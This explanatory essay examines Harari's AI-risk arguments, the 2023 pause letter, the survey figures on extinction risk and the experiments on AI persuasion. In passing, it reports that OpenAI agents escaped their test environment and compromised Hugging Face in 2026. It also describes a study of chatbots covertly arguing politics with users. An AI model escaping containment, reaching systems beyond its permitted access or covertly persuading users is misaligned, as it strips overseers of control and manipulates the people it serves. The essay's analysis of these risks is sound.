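# Yuval Noah Harari, the 2023 AI pause letter and his public case about AI risk

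## What did Harari sign in March 2023, and what reasons did he give?

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian and a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He specializes in medieval and military history, but most readers know him for *Sapiens*, a history of the human species, and its successors *Homo Deus* and *Nexus*, which runs from the Stone Age to artificial intelligence. The moderator at a talk he gave in California in October 2024 put his sales at over 45 million books in 65 languages, according to the Center for Humane Technology's transcript, *Yuval Noah Harari*. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems. That same month he and two technology campaigners published an essay in the New York Times about the danger of machines that master human language.

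His warnings draw on the idea, from his earlier books, that money, laws, gods and nations exist because many people believe the same stories. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, his interviewer Nathan Gardels summed up the premise as the claim that believable stories connect people and let them act together. Harari (2023), in *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, explained this to a conference audience using the example of money. He said a banknote is a worthless piece of paper, and more than 90 percent of money is only electronic information passing between computers. Money has value because people believe the story that bankers and finance ministers tell about it. He said human rights also came from people telling stories and writing laws, and can't be found in human DNA.

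Shared fictions like these can still matter and do harm. Harari told the interviewer Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *Why the world isn't fair*, that growing up amid war in Israel had made him ask why people fight. He concluded that they fight over stories in their minds rather than over food and territory, as wolves and chimpanzees do. The core of the New York Times essay is that if institutions consist of stories, a machine that tells stories well can affect those institutions.

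### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, organised the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. GPT-4, released on 14 March, was then OpenAI's newest large language model (a system that learns to produce language from large amounts of text). The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

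During those months, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public funding for safety research.

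The letter based its argument on four questions. Should we let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should we automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might in time "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should we risk losing control of our civilization? The letter said that unelected technology leaders must not make these decisions. It also said explicitly that it did not seek "a pause on AI development in general". Labs could keep improving their existing systems, and GPT-4 would stay on the market.

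Harari is sixth in FLI's list of prominent signatories, as "Author and Professor, Hebrew University of Jerusalem". The five names above his are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, followed by Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology and Harari's two co-writers at the New York Times, also signed. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

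The letter and the essay are easy to confuse because the same three men put their names to both within days. The letter is dated 22 March, but Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), four researchers who criticised it that week, say it appeared on Tuesday 28 March. Press coverage started on 29 March, when Mila (2023), the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, announced the letter to journalists and listed Harari first among the main co-signatories. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) appeared on 24 March. The essay therefore probably reached the public first, which may be why it mentions neither the letter nor a six-month pause. It is unclear whether Harari had already signed the letter by then.

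The essay calls on world leaders to "buy time" to update 19th-century institutions before societies come to depend on AI. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, pointed out the same day that it offered no specific ideas on regulation or legislation. The letter contains Harari's only concrete demand that March.

### The reasons he gave

Harari gave his reasons bit by bit over the next eighteen months. In April 2023 he gave an interview to the British newspaper The Telegraph, which La Voz's *Harari teme lo peor ante el avance de la Inteligencia Artificial* reported in Spanish. His main worry was democracy. He said that democracy is people talking to each other, and that it is finished if AI takes over the conversation. Authoritarian regimes have less to fear, he said, because they don't need that conversation. He asked readers to imagine arguing about politics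 online with someone who even sends a video of themselves talking, when no such person exists. He also said AI was the first technology in history that can make decisions by itself, including decisions about its own use. He wanted governments to set the rules because the heads of the big technology companies, two of whom he named, including his fellow signatory Musk, represent nobody except their shareholders.

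In September, when the six months were up, the Future of Life Institute published statements from well-known signatories in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Harari asked readers to suppose that astronomers had spotted a fleet of spaceships, due in a few years, carrying highly intelligent aliens who might cure cancer but might also enslave or exterminate humanity. He wrote that leading AI experts had given much the same warning six months earlier, except that this alien intelligence was coming from human laboratories. He called AI "alien" because it makes decisions and creates things in ways radically unlike human ones. Without action, he warned, people might within a few years "lose control of our planet and our future".

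By October 2024, when Harari appeared on stage with Raskin, his reason had become speed. He said AI need not be a bad technology, but it moves at an inorganic pace while humans are organic and adapt slowly, so the main requirement is "give us time". He drew a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, saying that nearly everything except the health of the planet was better in 2000 than in 1800, but that along the way nobody knew how to build an industrial society, so people tried out different models. One was empire, based on the theory that industry must control its raw materials and markets, and even Belgium took the Congo. Others were communist and fascist dictatorship. He gave humanity a C-minus for how it handled that period and feared what the same grade would mean with AI.

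The industrial comparison is the most historically serious of the three arguments, but it fits the letter worst. If societies needed generations to learn to live with steam engines, six months is very little time. The pause makes sense only as a first step, to allow time to set up regulators who could then control the pace for longer. The letter can be read that way, since it called for new regulatory authorities as well as a pause.

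### Training and release

In his own speeches, Harari also asked for something different from what he had signed. The letter was aimed at training, the process of building a model. In his April 2023 talk at the Frontiers Forum conference, Harari called on governments to immediately ban the public release of "any more revolutionary AI tools" until they were safe, and added that he was not talking about stopping all research.

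He supported this with two comparisons: drug companies cannot sell a new medicine before rigorous safety checks, and a biotech lab may study a virus but may not release it to impress shareholders. Harari and colleagues had already used both in the March essay to argue against entangling AI with billions of lives faster than cultures can absorb it. In an essay for The Economist at the end of April, excerpted in Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, he asked for an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for new technology. In July he told a United Nations summit that the crucial thing was to slow "deployment — not development", as The Sociable's *While we are learning to use AI* (2023) reported. He said an arms-race mentality made development very hard to stop, but a dangerous virus that stays in the laboratory is "fine" because "there is a margin of safety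 there".

The two requests would have stopped different things:

| Activity | Pause letter | Harari's release ban |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model more powerful than GPT-4 | Stops for at least six months | Continues |
| Using such a model inside the company | Impossible for models not yet trained | Continues |
| Releasing a powerful new tool built on GPT-4 or a weaker model | Continues | Stops until the tool is safe |
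| Offering GPT-4 itself, already public | Continues | Continues |

A release ban suits the fear he described to The Telegraph, because a chatbot can only corrupt public conversation if the public can talk to it. A voice-cloning tool weaker than GPT-4 might do more damage to that conversation than a stronger model that is never released. The ban is a much worse fit for the alien fleet comparison. If the worry is that people lose control of the system, the danger may begin before anyone outside the company has used it.

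Max Tegmark, the physicist who is president of FLI, made a related point in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). When Albergotti suggested that testing a finished AI comes too late, Tegmark answered that biosafety rules cover research as well as release. Governments heavily regulate research on engineering a deadlier bird flu, he said, and permit it, if at all, under close oversight. On that reading, the virus comparison supports the letter better than it supports Harari. In the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This also counts against Harari's position, because a rule against public release does not address that kind of escape. Harari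 himself had moved towards limits on development when he signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

Harari's own remarks point to a separate weakness in the drug comparison. In the 2024 conversation, he mocked companies that say they have tested a product and found it safe. He said nobody can test history in a laboratory or know what will happen once millions of people, political parties and armies have the product. If so, it is unclear what a developer would have to show before a regulator allowed release. A drug trial works because a few thousand patients represent the rest reasonably well, but no sample of users represents a whole democracy. Releasing a tool to small groups first would make the process somewhat more like a drug trial, though it would catch harm to individuals sooner than harm to public trust.

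### The case against a pause

The heads of the leading labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all refused to sign, Mallaby (2026) reports in *The Infinity Machine*. Hassabis asked who would have stopped apart from the people who signed. He said a pause would need the whole world to take part, including China, and somebody to monitor it. He also argued that a pause could make matters worse. If AI development stopped for ten years while chips and data centres kept improving, a teenager in a bedroom would have the computing power of a data centre when the moratorium ended. The world would then face a race among "random actors" instead of a few leading labs whose chiefs all know each other.

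The letter partly addressed enforcement by calling for verification and, as a fallback, a government moratorium, but it named no inspector and no penalty. Tegmark replied that the hardware is easy to monitor because few companies make the chips, and the big computing centres draw megawatts of power and are visible from space. He thought the China objection was overblown because the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to stop a Chinese company from building something that could overthrow it. Harari's answer on China was that releasing uncontrolled AI would spread chaos that dictatorships can contain more easily than open societies, so democracies that rush to release it would lose. This is a fair point about flooding one's own public with bots, but it doesn't address the military or scientific advantage that a rival might gain by continuing to train AI in private.

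How much chips would improve during a pause depends on its length. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. Ten years then multiplies it by 32, while six months adds about 19 percent. Hassabis's scenario is therefore a good argument against a long moratorium that doesn't limit chips, but a weak one against the letter's six-month minimum. But a pause short enough to avoid the objection is also too short to achieve much, and a longer one would need limits on hardware too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who considers AI catastrophe almost certain, withheld his signature because he wanted governments to ban frontier development outright, which is nearly the opposite of Hassabis's reason.

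Researchers whose work the letter cited had a different complaint. The first item in its first footnote is a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose title describes language models as systems that string words together without understanding them. The paper's four listed authors replied on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They argued that regulation should address transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. One of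 the four, Margaret Mitchell, added in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She was right, because the letter gives no threshold in computing power or test scores, and without one nobody could have verified the pause.

The charge that signatories cared only about imagined future minds is harder to sustain, because the first two of the letter's four questions are about propaganda and jobs. For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) questioned 37 signatories and found that many were not mainly worried about human extinction. They talked about convincing falsehoods, people bonding with chatbots, lost jobs, and the power of a few companies. Harari raised similar concerns in his Telegraph interview. But part of the criticism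 does apply to him, perhaps more than to the letter. The four critics hold that people and corporations do the harm and should answer for it, whereas Harari says that AI makes decisions by itself and calls it alien. That vocabulary can obscure the role of the company that built and sold the system.

### What came of it

No pause followed. Asked about this in 2024, Harari said of the letter, "It was a PR trick. Nobody really expected everybody to stop." Tegmark, the letter's organiser, had said much the same a year before, telling Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He mainly wanted to "legitimize" the conversation, because people were anxious about AI and feared being called scaremongers if they said so. Many of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec questioned had neither expected a pause nor argued for one, and hoped to alert developers, regulators and the public.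 Not expecting a pause doesn't make the request insincere, but the letter said "immediately", and a reader in March 2023 had no way of knowing that some of the people behind it meant it as a signal.

The letter did rather well as a signal, though its effect is hard to measure. Raskin oversimplified when he said in 2024 that people were not yet talking about the risks of AI before the letter and that everyone was afterwards. GPT-4 had come out the same month and would have started plenty of arguments without the letter. He also credited the letter with clearing the way for the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That statement did not ask anyone to stop anything. Altman and Hassabis, who had both refused to sign the letter in March, signed the statement, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. In September FLI pointed to a stronger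 draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. On the same page Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained of "a lot of talk" and no new laws.

In 2026, people inside the AI companies raised the question of a pause again. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios presented these remarks alongside US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's answer that America cannot pause because the Chinese won't.

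## How does the argument that AI "hacks" language work, and does it hold?

The pause letter put its worries as four questions and argued for none of them at length. Harari's own argument is in the New York Times op-ed, where Harari and colleagues call language "the operating system of human culture" and warn that AI can now hack it. An operating system is the software on which a computer's other programs run, so whoever controls it controls the rest. Without the metaphor, the argument goes like this:

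1. Culture and its institutions consist of language. Law, religion, money, nations and even computer code come out of words.
2. AI can now generate and manipulate language, in text, sound and images.
3. People rarely meet reality directly. They see it through culture, taking their political views from journalists and friends and some of their sexual preferences from art and religion.
4. So whoever produces the culture can shape what people believe and do, without force.
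5. Democracy is a conversation, and conversation relies on language, so democracy is the first thing to break.

The first three steps could all be true and the fourth still false. For example, someone can learn about the world from newspapers and still distrust them. The op-ed supports the fourth step by noting that no human can hope to beat a computer at chess and asking what happens when the same is true of art, politics or religion. But chess has fixed rules and a result that both players accept, and politics has neither. The op-ed also argues that AI would not need the killer robots of "The Terminator" or the brain implants of "The Matrix", because it could get humans to pull the trigger by telling them the right story.

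### From attention to intimacy

Harari expanded the argument twice the next month, in the Frontiers Forum talk and the essay for The Economist, which share much of their wording. He began the talk by arguing that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious or moving around the physical world as well as people do, if it could act through the people who listened to it. Science fiction usually assumes that a machine needs both abilities first. Harari saw no evidence of consciousness in ChatGPT, and self-driving cars kept missing their target dates.

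The larger addition was Harari's claim that the battle for human attention on social media was now shifting to intimacy. He made it in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* (Ynetnews's reprint of the Economist essay). His example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after announcing in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari thought the claim was probably false, but he was struck that Lemoine had risked a lucrative job for a chatbot, and he asked what else AI could induce people to do.

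The Lemoine case supports Harari's point that an AI need not be conscious to create emotional attachment, since only Lemoine had to feel attached. It is weak evidence for anything more. One engineer's experience does not show how often this happens, and as far as anyone knows, nobody was using LaMDA to steer him. Someone would have to direct the attachment to win votes or sell products this way.

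In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari explains why a machine might be better at intimacy than a spouse. He says people in a conversation are often waiting for their turn to speak or are too angry to listen, while a computer has no feelings to distract it and can give all its attention to the other person's. Fridman objected that we respect a friend partly because the friend sometimes doesn't listen. Harari replied that if psychologists found 17 percent inattention to be ideal, engineers could program exactly that amount.

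In both April texts, Harari also describes the AI adviser as an "oracle" and predicts machine-written scripture. Someone who asks the oracle for news, shopping advice and opinions, he argues, no longer needs a search engine, a newspaper or an advertisement. On scripture, he notes that followers of QAnon, the American conspiracy movement, revered anonymous online posts, which as far as he knew were written by humans. Religions have always claimed a nonhuman source for their holy books, he wrote, and soon the claim might be true. He said all this could end the human-dominated part of history, because AI, unlike a printing press, can write new books as well as spread ideas.

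Harari's argument that people will come to rely on AI as an oracle is stronger than his argument that AI could write the scriptures of a new cult. The oracle argument requires only that people find AI convenient, even if nobody mistakes a machine for a person or joins a new cult.

### Following money through the argument

Money illustrates step 1. Harari told Fridman that it is the most successful story ever told, because almost everybody believes in it, whichever god they worship. For step 2, an AI system can write an investment prospectus or imitate a finance minister's voice. Harari's human precedents are Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff, who created little real value but told very good stories. Bank deposits illustrate step 3. Hardly any depositors have read their bank's accounts, and they think the bank is sound because nobody they trust has told them otherwise.

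Suppose a hundred thousand depositors each get a call, in a voice they know, warning that their bank is about to fail. If enough of them take their money out, it does fail without anyone using force, which is step 4. At step 5, voters have to decide who bears the losses, in a public argument where they can't tell which participants are people.

The example works up to a point, but in ordinary times money depends on more than a story. Governments demand taxes in their own currency and punish people who don't pay, so residents need that currency whatever they think of the finance minister. Courts make debtors pay, and deposit insurance gives savers a reason not to join a bank run. A cryptocurrency with no state behind it is much closer to Harari's description.

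Harari can reply that courts and tax offices depend on fictions, since he told Fridman that any large-scale human cooperation has a fiction at its base. Police officers enforce the law because they believe in it, or at least in the value of their salaries. This is true, but the belief is hard to change because each officer expects the others to turn up for work. Persuading one officer that the state is a fiction changes very little, because his colleagues will still arrest him if he stops paying his taxes. An AI would have to change many people's expectations at about the same time. Bank runs show that this can happen, but not that anyone can cause it at will.

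An AI system that finds a flaw in a bank's software can also take the money without persuading anyone of anything. Harari said at the Frontiers Forum that people use language to give instructions to their bank, and he counted finding weaknesses in computer code among AI's new abilities. Exploiting those weaknesses is hacking in the ordinary sense, as in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The op-ed does not distinguish this from influencing people's beliefs when it lists computer code beside gods and money. The argument about democracy depends on AI being able to hack voters, which evidence that it can hack computers does not establish.

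### Text, attention and rival persuaders

The economist Pierre Lemieux took Harari's warning fairly seriously in his May 2023 Econlib response to the Economist essay, but some of his readers did not. One of them, MarkW, pointed out that millions of people already produce political content for free. "Attention is scarce, not text," he wrote. Lemieux replied that numbers matter because people find a claim more plausible when they encounter it repeatedly, and a hundred million bots could provide that repetition. MarkW asked where the bots would find readers. Another reader, Dylan, brought up text-message scams in which the swindler chats for weeks to win the victim's trust before asking for money. He said these scams currently take a lot of human labour, and chatbots could do the work instead.

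Harari's intimacy argument in effect answers MarkW's objection. A bot that talks with one person who comes back every evening already has that person's attention. The objection still works against bots that approach strangers, but it is much weaker against an assistant that people choose to open. Experiments have to establish how far such conversations change opinions.

Rival AI persuaders might also cancel each other out. If two parties send equally good bots to the same voter, the vote may end up roughly where it started, as it does with rival advertising. Harari himself imagines AI fighting AI for people's affections, and he doesn't explain why the two sides wouldn't offset each other. This is a decent answer to his fear of manipulation, but a poor answer to his second fear, that bots will damage public conversation. He argued that it is pointless to try to change a bot's opinions, while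 the bot learns from each exchange how to change yours. A debate full of such bots would waste everybody's time even if they were split evenly between the parties.

It also requires rivals, which is why the oracle matters. Lemieux wanted AI left free and spread among individuals, companies and decentralised governments, because he thought a state that controlled it would use it against disobedient citizens. Harari's 2024 book *Nexus* has some common ground with this. Robinson's Philosophy Now review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, recounts the book's point that democracies disperse information and decisions, which makes it harder for an AI to gain pervasive control. Robinson adds that if AI replaced every other source of information, nobody would correct its mistakes. On this view, the main concern is how many independent sources people still consult. The op-ed expresses more concern about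 the volume of machine-made culture.

### Social media as "first contact"

Harari and his two co-authors believe that something like this has already happened. They call social media the first contact between AI and humanity, and say that humanity lost. That AI chose which human posts to show people, based on how much reaction they would get, but wrote nothing itself. They blame it for polarisation, poorer mental health and the unravelling of democracy. They link to two Wall Street Journal reports on what Facebook knew about its own products, and to a poll in which 61 percent of Republicans said that Joe Biden had not won fairly.

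The Facebook reports are some evidence, since a company has little reason to invent bad news about itself. The poll is weak evidence because Donald Trump was telling his supporters in person that he had won, and a poll cannot separate his influence from that of a feed. *Nexus* has a better example, retold by Robinson, in which Facebook's algorithms actively promoted extremist voices and inflamed the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

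But the same book describes how printed tales of a satanic conspiracy stirred up the European witch hunts between about 1500 and 1700, without any algorithm. This example fits Harari's view that more information does not bring more truth, but it also makes AI look like the latest in a series of dangerous media rather than a break with all of them. Harari said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in reply to people who argue that earlier media turned out fine, that the people for whom they didn't are no longer here.

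The first-contact story supports the language argument less well than it seems to. Feed algorithms had no command of language, so if they did this much damage, command of language isn't what makes AI dangerous. The op-ed also warns of a curtain of illusions that people might never notice, but it says everyone is now aware of the downside of social media. It says nobody fixed the problem because too many institutions had become entangled with social media, which is a more ordinary and more believable danger than Plato's cave.

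### The answer on China

Harari answers the worry about losing to China by arguing that careless release of AI hurts democracies more than dictatorships, a claim that depends on step 5. At the Frontiers Forum he added that a democracy can only make rules by discussing them, so if it waits until the discussion has broken down, the only regulation left will be authoritarian. He also said that some rules, such as making bots identify themselves, benefit a country even if no rival adopts them.

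He is right about rules of that kind, since China gains nothing when American bots have to be identified as bots. It is less clear that dictators would do better overall. According to Robinson's summary of *Nexus*, "You can't send an AI to the gulag," and totalitarian systems send all their information to a centre that can't cope with it.

The objection persists. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. The public seems less worried about that possibility. In the poll it describes, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought the same about competing with China.

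Many people at AI companies take the rivalry more seriously than Harari did. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. They are concerned about AI that automates AI research, which a company can use privately for months.

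### Why "alien"?

A philosopher in the Frontiers audience asked Harari why he now called AI "alien" rather than "artificial". He answered that humans do produce AI, but that it increasingly learns and adapts by itself, and that "artificial" is "a kind of wishful thinking, that it's still under our control". He said that nobody knows how to pull the plug anymore. This was wrong in April 2023, because OpenAI could have switched off the servers that ran GPT-4. The claim sounds less far-fetched since agents escaped their test environment in 2026.

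One difficulty for the argument is that language models learn from human writing. Harari concedes that AI will imitate human examples at first, but he expects its culture to move further from ours each year. *Nexus* gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat a top master of the board game Go in 2016 with the help of a move that baffled expert observers. Go suits his argument because a program can always find out whether it has won, while a new religion or novel has no final score. However, a company can count the hours people spend with a religion or novel, and that count may work well enough as a score.

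The word "alien" also fits poorly with the point about intimacy, because a machine that comforts people has to be very good at seeming human, and it gets that skill from us. Harari put the point better on the podcast, where he spoke of an intelligence "that we don't understand, but it understands us". That imbalance would be just as dangerous if the machine's tastes were entirely familiar. Robinson doubts the dividing line between people and machines. He argues that technology already repairs and replaces parts of human bodies, and he expects people and machines to converge, with descendants who will "still be us".

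### The aeroplane and the survey

Harari and his colleagues open the op-ed with a different fear, asking readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10 percent chance that it will crash and kill everyone. They then report that half of the more than 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies who answered a 2022 survey thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that future AI will wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power.

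AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) does not quite bear this out. The research group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two big machine learning conferences the year before, and 738 replied, or 17 percent. A paper at one of those conferences doesn't make its author an engineer of GPT-4. And only random subsets of the 738 saw the questions that the op-ed paraphrases:

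| Question in 2022 | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Asked of respondents generally | 5% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 people | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 162 people | 10% |

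The op-ed combines the wording of the second question with the number from the third. Half of 162 is 81 people. The third question also describes a narrower event than the second, so its probability should be lower. AI Impacts suggested that respondents rated it higher because of chance differences between the groups, or because people tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one. In the op-ed's defence, 48 percent of respondents to the broad first question gave a chance of at least 10 percent, though a quarter put it at zero.

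The right number might not have changed anything, since few people would board at 5 percent either. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) identifies a bigger problem with the comparison, which is that crash odds come from over a hundred years of aviation data, while extinction odds come from no data at all. She calls the extinction odds "a hunch with a percent sign". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, agrees that the forecasts are rough, but argues that every policy on AI is a bet on somebody's guess about the future, and that the survey responses at least disprove the claim that nobody in the field is worried.

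Critics also suspect that people worried about AI were more likely to take part in the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined the 2023 survey because he thought its questions took the existential-risk perspective. Grace replies that the invitations did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5 percent median as everyone else. This answers most of the suspicion, but it also weakens the comparison of respondents to the engineers who built a plane, since some of them had barely thought about the subject.

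The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents, and the median answers to its extinction questions were again 5 or 10 percent. More than half the respondents also thought AI's effect on misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern. That result is far more relevant to the rest of the op-ed than the extinction estimates are.

In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most, and only 3 percent named existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 9 percent named misinformation. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent of them saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 9 percent saw more risks than benefits. These results are compatible with the earlier survey, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and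 still worry more about fraud. Grace also points out that only 4 percent of the researchers the London team approached took part.

Some AI researchers now give odds of human extinction in public. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of it happening within a decade at over 10 percent (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Forecasters have turned to smaller disasters, which are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping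 frontier development, an issue the 2022 percentages did not address.

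## What does the evidence show about AI persuasion, companionship and elections?

Experiments provide better evidence on whether AI's command of language gives it power over people than surveys do on the odds of extinction. Harari's 2023 argument implies that AI will persuade better than people do, gain influence by becoming intimate with them, and disrupt elections. As an example of the last, he asked his Frontiers Forum audience to think about the 2024 American presidential race. Researchers have since found that AI is more persuasive than people, at least in typed conversation. The evidence on intimacy is thin, and the elections of 2024 and 2026 passed without the disruption he feared.

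### Persuasion

In May 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that chatbots had no consistent advantage over human persuasion (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). Ten months later, Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

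*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively, which is a harder test than comparing it with an advertisement. The paper reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. They weren't told whether the partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with a bot about something non-political, and the shifts below are relative to that group.

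| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to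 canvassers whose firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

Harari was right about the outcome, then, but probably wrong about the reason. In their op-ed, he and his colleagues imagined a machine that exploits "the weaknesses, biases and addictions of the human mind". The AI in these experiments seems to have won by writing more, and faster. It sent messages of 294 words in under a second, while a debater needed a minute and a half to write 54, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

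The experiments published in *Science* in late 2025 suggest the same conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence was more persuasive than telling it to use stories or reframe the issue in moral terms, which is a difficulty for a theory that stories are what move people. Giving the model personal information about the participant increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. But that information was limited to a short questionnaire, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that has read someone's messages for years.

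*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's opinions of election candidates. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* reports that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020. Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, and the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

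Most of the shift fades. Hackenburg and his co-authors went back to their debate participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3, was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had gone too. In the Science experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of one model's effect remained after a month, and PsyPost reports that about a third of the Nature effect lasted some weeks.

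A change of opinion that mostly fades within a year falls far short of a new religion. But outside an experiment, a chatbot could raise the subject again a week later. These experiments measured how a single conversation affected one person's view while that person's friends, newspapers and schools stayed the same. They can't show what happens when a whole society hears the same arguments for years and people repeat them to each other.

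### The unnoticed curtain

To create the "curtain of illusions" that Harari warned of in the op-ed, an AI would have to change people's minds without their knowing it was trying to.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come closest to testing this. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

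The most likely explanation is that the covert bot had few chances to bring up policy. A request for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet offers no natural opening to discuss taxes, and a bot that put 37 facts about economic policy into a chat about dinner would reveal what it was doing. In an open conversation, every message can be about the policy, which is a huge advantage if persuasion depends on the number of claims. Timing may also account for some of the gap, since the open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks and its effect had less time to fade.

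This counts heavily against the curtain as the op-ed describes it, because a bot loses most of its persuasive power if it stays hidden. But one point is an average across all users. If one company's assistant pushed hundreds of millions of people the same way, it could decide a close vote. Nobody knows whether the effect would reach six points in a year or stay at one. The comparison group also used a chatbot, so the experiment can't detect any slant that ordinary chatbots give all their users, which would be the more natural way for a culture to drift.

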